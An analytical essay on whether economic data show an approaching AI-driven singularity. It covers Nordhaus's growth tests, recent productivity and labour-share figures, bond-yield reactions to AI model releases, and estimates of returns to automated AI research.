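Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. He writes that growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years, though it becomes unusually fast decades earlier. The table shows results from the same equations, assuming that capital initially earns 30% of income and that capital and output initially grow at the same rate. It also includes an elasticity of 2 for comparison.

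| Year | Capital's share (elasticity 1.25) | Growth (elasticity 1.25) | Capital's share (elasticity 2) | Growth (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.3% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 36% | 5.3% | 47% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 43% | 6.5% | 66% | 11% |
| 30 | 51% | 8.2% | 83% | 18% |
| 40 | 59% | 11% | 95% | 32% |
| 60 | 77% | 20% | – | – |

Growth passes 20% after about 61 years with an elasticity of 1.25, and after about 32 years with an elasticity of 2. It takes longer at 1.25 because capital's share responds only weakly to better capital. To raise the share from 30% to 80%, effective capital per worker (quantity times quality) has to grow about 71,000-fold at an elasticity of 1.25, but only 87-fold at 2. At 1.08, it would have to grow more than ten trillion-fold. A singularity would therefore hardly ever happen in practice with an elasticity barely above 1, even though it is theoretically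 possible.

An approaching singularity would probably be detectable in capital's share of income before it was detectable in growth. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth rises by only one percentage point in the first decade, and even a sudden jump of that size takes about 18 years to detect. Capital's share rises by six points over the same decade. In Nordhaus's American data, the share stayed between 30% and 42% for 67 years, so an observer would probably notice a steady climb like this within 10 to 15 years. Other things can also raise capital's share, so the observer would still have to wait for growth data to confirm the cause.

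The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of computers by making all capital, including buildings and lorries, improve by 10% a year. It also leaves out the intelligence explosion, because the 10% rate never changes, whereas I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines ever faster. Explosive growth in this model comes from ordinary progress in computing combined with easy substitution. The tests therefore measure whether information capital is taking over production, and a failure would not refute Good's claim about AI research.

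The exact threshold for explosive growth matters much less than the elasticity. An economy doubles in 3.8 years if it grows by 20% a year, and in 2.6 years if it grows by 30%, which is Davidson's threshold for the world economy. In the simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes only about ten years to rise from 20% to 30%. Davidson also cites a draft by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year. She gave it a probability of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so she expected it much sooner than Nordhaus did.

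### Six tests and two weak passes

The 2017 draft applies six tests to the American economy.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Main figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | 0.66 or 1.08, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below the 1950s | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
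| Rising ratio of capital to output | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital | 4.6% of private capital in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Progress hidden by mismeasurement | No broad acceleration outside computing | Negative |

Economists disagree about the elasticity, which is the most important number here. Recent estimates that Nordhaus cites range from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for worldwide data. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that new technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias. Capital's share may have risen because firms could easily replace workers with capital or because new technology favoured capital, and these data don't show which.

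The productivity test is clearer. Growth in American total factor productivity rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has mostly been slow since 1970. Passing this test would be weak evidence for a singularity, because many other things can raise productivity, but a long enough failure would count heavily against one.

Capital's share passes this test. Nordhaus extends its trend in a straight line and estimates that it will reach 80%, the level at which growth exceeds 20% in his simulation, in 2100, give or take 20 years. He admits that this is a primitive exercise, and it doesn't fit his own model, in which the share rises faster over time. In the simulation above, the share goes from 40% to 80% in about 48 years, which gives a date in the 2060s if the count starts in 2015.

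But the American economy was not following the simulated path either. When capital's share reaches 40% in the simulation, output grows by about 6% a year, more than twice the American rate at the time. Something other than this mechanism was probably raising capital's share, and some economists suspect housing or measurement errors.

The ratio of capital to output should rise ever faster as information capital makes up more of the capital stock. The ratio has fallen since 1960, even after government statisticians adjust for quality. The stock of computers grew about 21 percentage points a year faster than output in the 1990s, but only 6 points faster in 2000–2012.

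Information capital's share of all private capital passes its test, though most of the rise happened before 1990. At the average pace since 1960, the share would reach 80% in about 2150, but at the 1990–2012 pace it would take more than 400 years. The share for computers alone fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, because their prices fell faster than firms' purchases of them grew.

A long investment boom could change this result. If information capital grew by 20% a year and all other capital by 2%, its share of the total would rise from 10% to 80% in 22 years. The draft's figures stop in 2012, before AI companies began building data centres on today's scale. An updated test should include data centres, which the accounts may list as buildings.

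### Could the statistics be hiding the acceleration?

Hal Varian, the chief economist at Google, argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that official statistics missed. Smartphone cameras show how statistics could miss such gains. Nordhaus reports that the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and took pictures about as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200. People also began taking about twenty times as many photos. He estimates the unmeasured benefit at roughly $25 billion a year.

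Nordhaus replies that businesses buy about 77% of information technology, and that errors in measuring these purchases affect the buyers' measured productivity. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline appears to get more output from the same inputs, and its measured productivity rises. Unmeasured progress in computing should therefore cause productivity to accelerate in many other industries. Nordhaus compared 1987–2000 with 2000–2014 and found no general acceleration. In computers and electronics, the one industry with extraordinary growth, growth fell from 11.0% a year to 4.5%.

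This argument doesn't cover technology that consumers buy, which made up about 2.5% of the economy. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics underestimate productivity growth there by 10 points a year, surely an upper bound, and calculates that measured growth in the whole economy would then be 0.025 points too low. He seems to have misplaced a decimal point, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity in 2000–2014. Mismeasurement could therefore explain a modest part of the productivity slowdown, but it is too small to conceal growth anywhere close to 20%.

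### From the drafts to the published version

The list of tests changed over the years. According to Futurism, an early version had seven tests, two of them positive. A forum discussion of the published paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six, with falling prices for capital goods and accelerating wages replacing the elasticity and mismeasurement tests. The capital-price and wage tests were both negative, since the prices of most capital goods other than computers fell slowly and wage growth was slowing.

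In the 2017 simulation, rapid wage growth is a sign that machines are replacing people. Wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80 because the economy grows explosively, even though labour's share of it shrinks. American real wages grew by only 2.0% a year in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013, according to the draft.

The 2021 version reached the same conclusion but stated it more cautiously. In its opening pages, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls the result tentative and recommends the tests as early warning signs. He seems to have updated only some of the data. In the files released as *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), the capital stock spreadsheet dates from June 2014, while the productivity spreadsheets date from 2019. The published tests of the capital stock therefore probably include no data from the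 past decade.

### The American economy in late 2026

Productivity growth, measured as output per hour in nonfarm businesses, has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the average since 1947, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the newer figures.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
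| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Growth has returned to roughly its post-1947 average, so it looks fast only in comparison with the weak decade before the pandemic. The increase of 0.7 percentage points is also small compared with the usual variation from year to year. If yearly growth typically varies by 1.5 points, a 0.7-point increase takes about 36 years to detect.

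The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures swing too much to support a conclusion. Productivity in the whole business sector, which includes farms, fell at an annual rate of 1.0% in early 2025 and was rising at 5.2% two quarters later. Annual growth in that sector slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025.

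Average productivity growth depends heavily on the starting date. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* gives an average of 2.6% a year from the end of 2022, against 1.1% in 2013–2018. Starting at the end of 2022 leaves out the jump in 2020–21, which Haver attributes to emergency measures during the pandemic. But 2022 was a poor year for productivity, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

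Output per hour also rises when firms give their workers more equipment, even if technology doesn't improve. If capital earns 40% of income and capital per hour starts growing one point faster, output per hour grows 0.4 points faster. That would be more than half of the increase since 2019. Total factor productivity excludes this effect, so it is the better test during an investment boom.

The change in labour's share is more striking. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports as the lowest since the series began in 1947. The September release had put the second quarter at 52.8%, so 53.0% can be a record low only if the Bureau has since revised the earlier figures upwards. Nordhaus counts all income that doesn't go to labour as capital income, so capital's share is about 47%. At 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take 70 years to reach 80%, or about 39 years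 on the accelerating path in his model.

Higher prices and profits could explain much of the recent fall in labour's share. In the year to mid-2026, labour costs per unit of output in the business sector rose by 1.4%, while all other payments per unit rose by 8.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8%. Labour's share falls whenever firms raise prices faster than pay, whether or not they adopt new machines. The share had also been falling gradually since about 1980, long before today's AI.

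Wages don't fit the singularity explanation either. In the simulation, real wages grow by more than 3% a year from the start, but The Tribune reports that real hourly pay grew only 1.0% over the latest year. Since 2017, the productivity test has gone from a clear failure to an ambiguous result, and the capital share test passes more strongly than before. Together, these results still look more like a strong period for profits than the start of Nordhaus's singularity.

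### What the failed tests rule out

Hanson responded to the 2015 version in *Failed Singularity Model*. He accepted that the data had rejected four of the six predictions, but he pointed out that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. He asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

He is right that the tests differ in how much they rule out. For example, a singularity could happen without a rising ratio of capital to output if AI systems made existing factories much more productive. Capital's share might not rise much if competition kept driving down the price of AI services. A singularity is less likely to fail the productivity test, since growth of 20% a year would require either far higher productivity or an enormous increase in inputs.

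A defender of the singularity hypothesis who rejects Nordhaus's model should propose another one and name the signs it predicts. Hanson's own theory of successive growth eras predicts rapid growth within a small sector. Most of Nordhaus's tests use totals for the whole economy, so they provide little evidence for or against Hanson's theory.

### A sudden change in what AI can do

Another objection is that trends from before modern AI can't show what will happen once AI can do most jobs. The tests rely on the elasticity changing slowly, if at all. Nordhaus recognises the problem and gives the example of airline pilots. Reducing the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite. Decades of data on the first kind of change wouldn't show that the second was coming.

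Nordhaus also considers a reason why substitution might stay difficult. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race between automation and the creation of new tasks at which people are better. On their view, by the time AI could do all the work of 2016, there would be new kinds of work for people. Nordhaus replies that sufficiently intelligent machines would take over automation itself, and could then automate new tasks faster than they appeared. They disagree about how well AI will handle work that doesn't exist yet, and the past elasticity of substitution between computers and labour is weak evidence about that.

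The objection is a good reason to distrust the date of 2100, but the tests can still be useful. In the simulation, if the elasticity jumped from 1.25 to 2, capital's share would rise from 30% to 38% within five years, while growth would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points. Capital's share might therefore reveal a sudden change in substitution within a few years, if analysts could distinguish that change from a boom in profits.

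In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant calls Nordhaus's method "a much more opinionated model of what technological change would look like" and notes that its data cover a short period, but still counts the tests as evidence. The participant argues that periods of slow growth tend to last, so the recent one should push back the expected date, perhaps by 20 to 40 years. On economic arguments alone, this participant would put the probability of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50%, with a meaningful chance that it comes soon. That seems sensible, since the tests count against an early date without ruling it out.

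### How long can adoption lags explain ordinary growth?

New technologies often take decades to raise productivity. The first factories to adopt electricity often replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the same layout. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. In the United States, this happened mostly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

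The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related effect they call the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major technology have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and build new processes. National accounts include the hours spent on this work but mostly leave out the know-how it creates, so productivity at first looks worse than it is. Later the firms use that know-how to produce ordinary output, and productivity growth looks better than it is.

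Suppose employees spend 2% of their hours reorganising work around AI. Measured productivity is then about 2% too low. If they do the same the next year, measured productivity is still about 2% too low, but its growth rate is correct. To hide one point of growth every year for a decade, the unmeasured work would have to increase every year until it took up about 10% of all hours. The J-curve could easily hide the beginning of a modest acceleration, but it could not hide explosive growth for long. It could also produce a false sign of acceleration later, when the delayed benefits of earlier work appear all at once.

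Partial adoption makes the early effects even smaller. If companies that account for a fifth of all working hours use AI, and it saves them 5% of those hours, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 1%. Spread over five years, that adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation.

Even within a company that uses AI heavily, faster work on one task may not produce much more output. For example, if writing code takes a third of the effort needed to release a program, and AI makes only that part three times as fast, the total effort falls by 22%. Testing, review and decisions about what to build still take as long as before. The company can then release 29% more programs, assuming that customers want them. Counting lines of code would show a much larger gain than the company's accounts would.

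In a survey of economists by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), 70% expected AI to give productivity a modest-to-moderate boost over the next three years, and 4% expected a transformative one. If the majority is right, growth in 2029 will look ordinary whether or not AI eventually causes a singularity.

Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation for ordinary growth today, but if it is correct, the firms and industries that adopt AI first should pull ahead of similar ones that waited. If early adopters are still growing no faster after ten years of heavy use, slow adoption will be a poor explanation. Investors don't have to wait for factories and offices to reorganise, so if they expect explosive growth, bond yields should rise before productivity does.

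## Interest rates as an advance sign of explosive growth

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real, or inflation-adjusted, interest rates should already be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon or to kill everyone, and some of those who expect to be richer would also like to borrow against their future income. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

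Shares in AI companies are a worse guide than interest rates. Extinction would make the shares worthless, and the company that succeeds may not be publicly traded. Faster growth would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, which could cancel out the effect of higher profits on share prices.

### From growth to interest rates

Suppose someone gives up a little spending today and lends the money for a year. She has lent the right amount if the satisfaction she gives up today equals the satisfaction she expects from spending the money, with interest, next year. Two things make next year's spending worth less to her. She is impatient, and if she will be richer by then, an extra dollar will matter less. The real interest rate r has to compensate her for both:

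r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is her impatience, g is the expected growth of her consumption, and σ is her willingness to shift spending between years. The formula assumes that each 1% rise in consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 1/σ percent.

The table shows the real interest rate if impatience is 1% a year and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%.

| Willingness to shift spending (σ) | Rate with 2% growth | Rate with 10% growth |
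|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |

Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the rate triples even if σ is 2.

These figures assume that everyone is sure of the faster growth. Rates would move much less if investors thought it merely possible. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that extra money is worthless, and otherwise expect ordinary growth. They would pay 10% less for a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points.

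| Chance that money is worthless by the payment date | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are upper limits for explosive growth, because people who are merely much richer still have some use for money. Low yields are therefore evidence against a widespread and confident belief in explosive growth, but they are compatible with most investors giving it a 10% chance. Yields measure only what investors believe, so their value as evidence about growth depends on how well informed investors are.

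### Do real rates follow growth?

Earlier studies often found a weak or negative link between growth and real interest rates, which Chow and colleagues attribute to how those studies measured rates. In the short run, a central bank that raises rates slows the economy, which hides any effect of growth on rates. Many studies also estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is unreliable when inflation changes quickly.

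They instead used inflation-protected government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. In roughly 400 observations, the real rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher where expected growth was one point higher. They also studied a larger sample, of up to 89 countries and about 2,000 observations, using ordinary bonds and subtracting forecasts of inflation. In that sample, the real rate was only 0.2 points higher for each extra point of expected growth.

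The authors put more trust in changes over time. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. At that average, the rise from 2% to 10% growth would add about 4 points to real rates. However, this calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, because they left out cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point between consecutive surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes. Other causes of rate changes could easily hide the effect of a moderate rise in expected growth, but probably not the effect of a rise large enough to count as explosive.

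They also compared real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. This is weak evidence. The American series starts in 1999 and the comparison ends in 2022, so the 20-year periods overlap almost completely. Populations also aged over these decades, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates. A causal test based on new patents was still unfinished in the 2023 version.

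### What has raised yields since 2020?

In the January 2023 essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put the American ten-year real rate at 1.6% and noted that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a yield of −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that market prices did not reflect a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction within 30 to 50 years.

Real rates have since risen, as believers in explosive growth would expect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate, the real short-term rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. Their estimates from bond prices rose by about one percentage point between the lows of 2020–21 and late 2025, mostly before 2024. With σ at 1, that rise would match one extra percentage point of expected growth, which is far from explosive.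 Real yields in 2026 were still well below where they stood before they rose during the 1990s productivity boom, according to Matthew Klein's newsletter *The Overshoot*.

Even this modest rise has several possible causes besides expected growth. Inflation risk is the easiest to remove because it mainly affects ordinary bonds. In 2026, an oil shock connected with Iran unsettled bond markets, and such a shock can raise yields on ordinary bonds even if nobody changes their view of growth. Inflation-protected yields exclude most of this effect, but they still include the compensation investors want for tying up their money.

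Public debt is harder to separate, because increased government borrowing also raises real rates by competing for the same savings. The economist Thomas Laubach, whom Christensen and Rudebusch cite, estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in projected deficits relative to GDP adds about a quarter of a point to long-term real rates.

Companies that borrow to build data centres could also push up interest rates, even if the people who buy their bonds expect no acceleration in growth. A Reuters column from 2026 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will total $7.6 trillion over five years. One way to tell the two causes apart is to look at interest rates for distant years. A building boom should mostly affect rates while it lasts, whereas expectations of explosive growth in the 2040s should mostly raise rates for that decade.

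Christensen and Rudebusch tried to separate some of these causes by date. They listed 52 days with news about the federal budget and 26 days on which AI companies released major models, then added up the changes in the natural rate from the day before each event to the day after. The budget news accounted for about 20% of the rise since 2020. Around the AI releases, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News from the Federal Reserve didn't explain any of the rise either, so they call the rise a puzzle.

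Their method would miss slow changes in belief, such as a growing conviction over several years that AI will matter. But most of the rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first on their list, so AI is not an obvious explanation for it.

### Yields fall when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had already found that yields moved in the same surprising direction. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

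The paper repeats the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to check whether this was luck. In the window from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after, a movement this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%.

They then split the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website where people predict when general AI will arrive. The predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, and did so over both windows. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predict.

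The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Christensen and Rudebusch, using three-day windows, find a fall of about 0.01 points per release. Their estimate may be small partly because they measured the natural rate rather than yields, but timing probably matters more, because Andrews and Farboodi find that the fall begins 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers often have early access, so news may leak. But longer windows include more unrelated news, and they overlap heavily in 2025, which had 16 release dates.

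In a simple model, each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Investors probably didn't become that much more pessimistic about growth during an AI boom. Alternatively, the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance could have fallen by a total of 2.9 points, but only if it started at least that high.

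Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether that probability explains everything. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day would both become worthless in such a future, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices the same. The ratio rose for bonds with nine or more years to run, though the rise was only marginally significant. Something else must also have contributed, perhaps lower expectations of inflation.

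### Gains that go to a few

A better explanation for the falling yields may be that investors expect faster growth but don't expect to share in it equally. Workers who expect AI to make the owners of AI companies very rich, but fear for their own jobs and wages, would save more and buy safe bonds. That would lower yields even if average income were about to soar. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

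If he is right, low real yields are almost no evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth. But the conclusion depends on the model's details. An earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumes that AI's gains would go to people in proportion to their wealth. In that model, people compete to save, yet interest rates still rise substantially before the technology arrives.

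Chow and colleagues accept that risk can lower rates, and their formula subtracts a term that depends on the variance of growth. With σ at 1, expected growth of 10% would leave the real rate at 3% only if the standard deviation of yearly growth were about 40 percentage points. Risk on that scale is implausible for a whole country's consumption, but less so for that of a worker who might either lose her job or own part of a booming industry. The objection is therefore much stronger if AI's gains are very unequal.

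*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Daniel Björkegren, gives some indirect support to the idea that the distribution of AI's gains matters. He found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Open models might spread the gains more widely, but they also differ from closed ones in other ways.

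Another explanation is that rich people save more of their income, so gains that go to them could create a glut of savings. Another is that faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this explanation because the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

Even widely shared growth might not reduce the value of extra money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon matter little. But someone who expects an expensive treatment for ageing to become available in 2045 has good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues concede that new goods could keep rates low in this way, but extinction risk would still raise them.

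### Can the market be this wrong?

In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues argued that either explosive growth is probably decades away or markets are "radically underestimating" how soon advanced AI will arrive. In the second case, anyone who recognizes the mistake could profit by betting that long-term rates will rise.

An investor who makes that bet can lose money even if she is right about AI. Suppose she bets against a 30-year bond that makes one payment and yields 2%. If the yield rises to 3%, the bond loses about a quarter of its value and she makes a good profit. But if the yield first falls to 1%, the price rises by about a third, and she may have to close her position at a loss long before anyone finds out whether she was right. She also has to profit early enough to spend the money, which would be little use to her after extinction or in a world of abundance.

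An investor who bets on explosive growth doesn't need to wait for it to happen, only for other investors to change their minds. People who expect to be rich can also act on that belief by saving less. Rates would rise if a large share of the world's savers did this, but those savers include pension funds and central banks that hold bonds for other reasons. A few thousand well-informed people in the AI industry could be right and still have almost no effect on a 30-year yield. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

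The bond market's reaction to new models makes it harder to argue that investors ignore AI. They may still misjudge it, since most have no special knowledge of how fast AI research is progressing or how much AI speeds it up.

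## Research productivity and the strength of the feedback loop

AI research can keep speeding itself up only if better AI systems add research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists measure this balance with the returns to research, r, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient, and their company's stock of chips stays the same. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. A round is the time it takes for cumulative research input to double. Suppose the first round takes 12 months.

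| Round | Length at r = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards | Length at r = 1.3 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.6 times | 12 months | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 2.6 times | 9.7 months | 6.1 times |
| 3 | 18.2 months | 4.3 times | 7.9 months | 14.9 times |

Each round needs twice as much research as the one before. With r at 1.3, the AI workforce grows about 2.5-fold per round, so the next round takes 19% less time. If r stayed at 1.3, efficiency would become infinite after about five years and four months. With r at 0.7, the workforce grows 1.6-fold, so the next round takes 23% longer, and efficiency still rises but ever more slowly.

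In this example, two years of good measurements would probably be enough to tell the two cases apart. Yearly growth in efficiency would rise from 146% to about 212% if r is 1.3, and fall from 62% to 49% if r is 0.7. But people still do much of the research, and companies keep buying chips, so for now researchers have to estimate r indirectly.

### Ideas get harder to find

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad reports that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the same percentage growth took about 18 times as much research effort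 in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad finds the same pattern in drug development and agriculture. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

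He is probably right about that, but falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out self-acceleration. Over the 43 years of the chip example, research effort doubled about 4.2 times and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r roughly 5, far above the threshold, even though research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Chips caused no explosion because extra transistors did not turn into extra chip researchers. If they had, the research workforce would have grown much faster than the problems got harder.

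The figure of 5 also depends on counting transistors. If we measured chips by something that improved more slowly, r would be lower.

Thorstad adds that the effect of even slightly diminishing returns would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But the AI workforce would also compound over those cycles, and r already accounts for both effects. His argument therefore works if r is below 1 or later falls below 1.

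A standard equation for the growth of technology shows what r consists of:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, are λ/β. If AI systems supply the labour, L rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. This exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so r and the exponent in the growth equation have the same threshold of 1.

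AI could change λ in either direction. A million copies of one model may share the same blind spots and keep trying the same ideas, so they could achieve much less than a million different people. But the copies are all equally capable, whereas a company that keeps hiring eventually has to take weaker candidates.

### Estimates for AI software

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that the uncertainty is substantial and the analysis relies on limited data.

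Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate r more simply. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency triples if developers need only a third as much computing power to train an equally capable model. They assume that efficiency and inputs both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1, the threshold.

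But estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows what r would be under several of these estimates if inputs triple every year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
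| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, newer estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth rate of inputs is also uncertain. If inputs quadruple every year instead of tripling, the middle estimate of r falls from 1.0 to 0.8. These figures are too rough to show whether r is above or below 1.

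Two earlier studies, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), examined the history of software and AI algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both suggest that better algorithms alone don't make the next improvement easy enough to sustain acceleration. That would also require feedback from AI systems doing research.

Feedback loops can also run through fields other than software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This shows that weak feedback in several places can add up, but the result is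 only as reliable as the simulation's input values.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The returns to research show what extra effort achieves. To find out whether the whole loop accelerates, we also need to know how much effort a better model adds. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. (The third number in the formula, 6.5, is the points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1.) For r to equal 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. The 4.5 points would then roughly double research effort, which would double efficiency again.

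The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

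The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they say. It comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. Labour is also only part of research. If it makes up a third of the cost and contributes in proportion to that share, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by about 59%, or 3% per point.

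Other uncertainties weaken this conclusion. At 9% per point, the loop would pass the threshold if r were above about 1.8, which is within the range that Ho and Whitfill found. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of rapid change. If the first 8 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19%, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. I still expect the true figure to be below 15%, because the survey's exaggeration probably matters more, but the margin is too small to be reassuring.

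Another way to estimate the gain, without surveys, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number that compares the value of better models with that of more copies. In older data, this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. With r at 1, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on AI labour to reach the threshold if the number is 0.3, and could not reach it if the number is 0.15.

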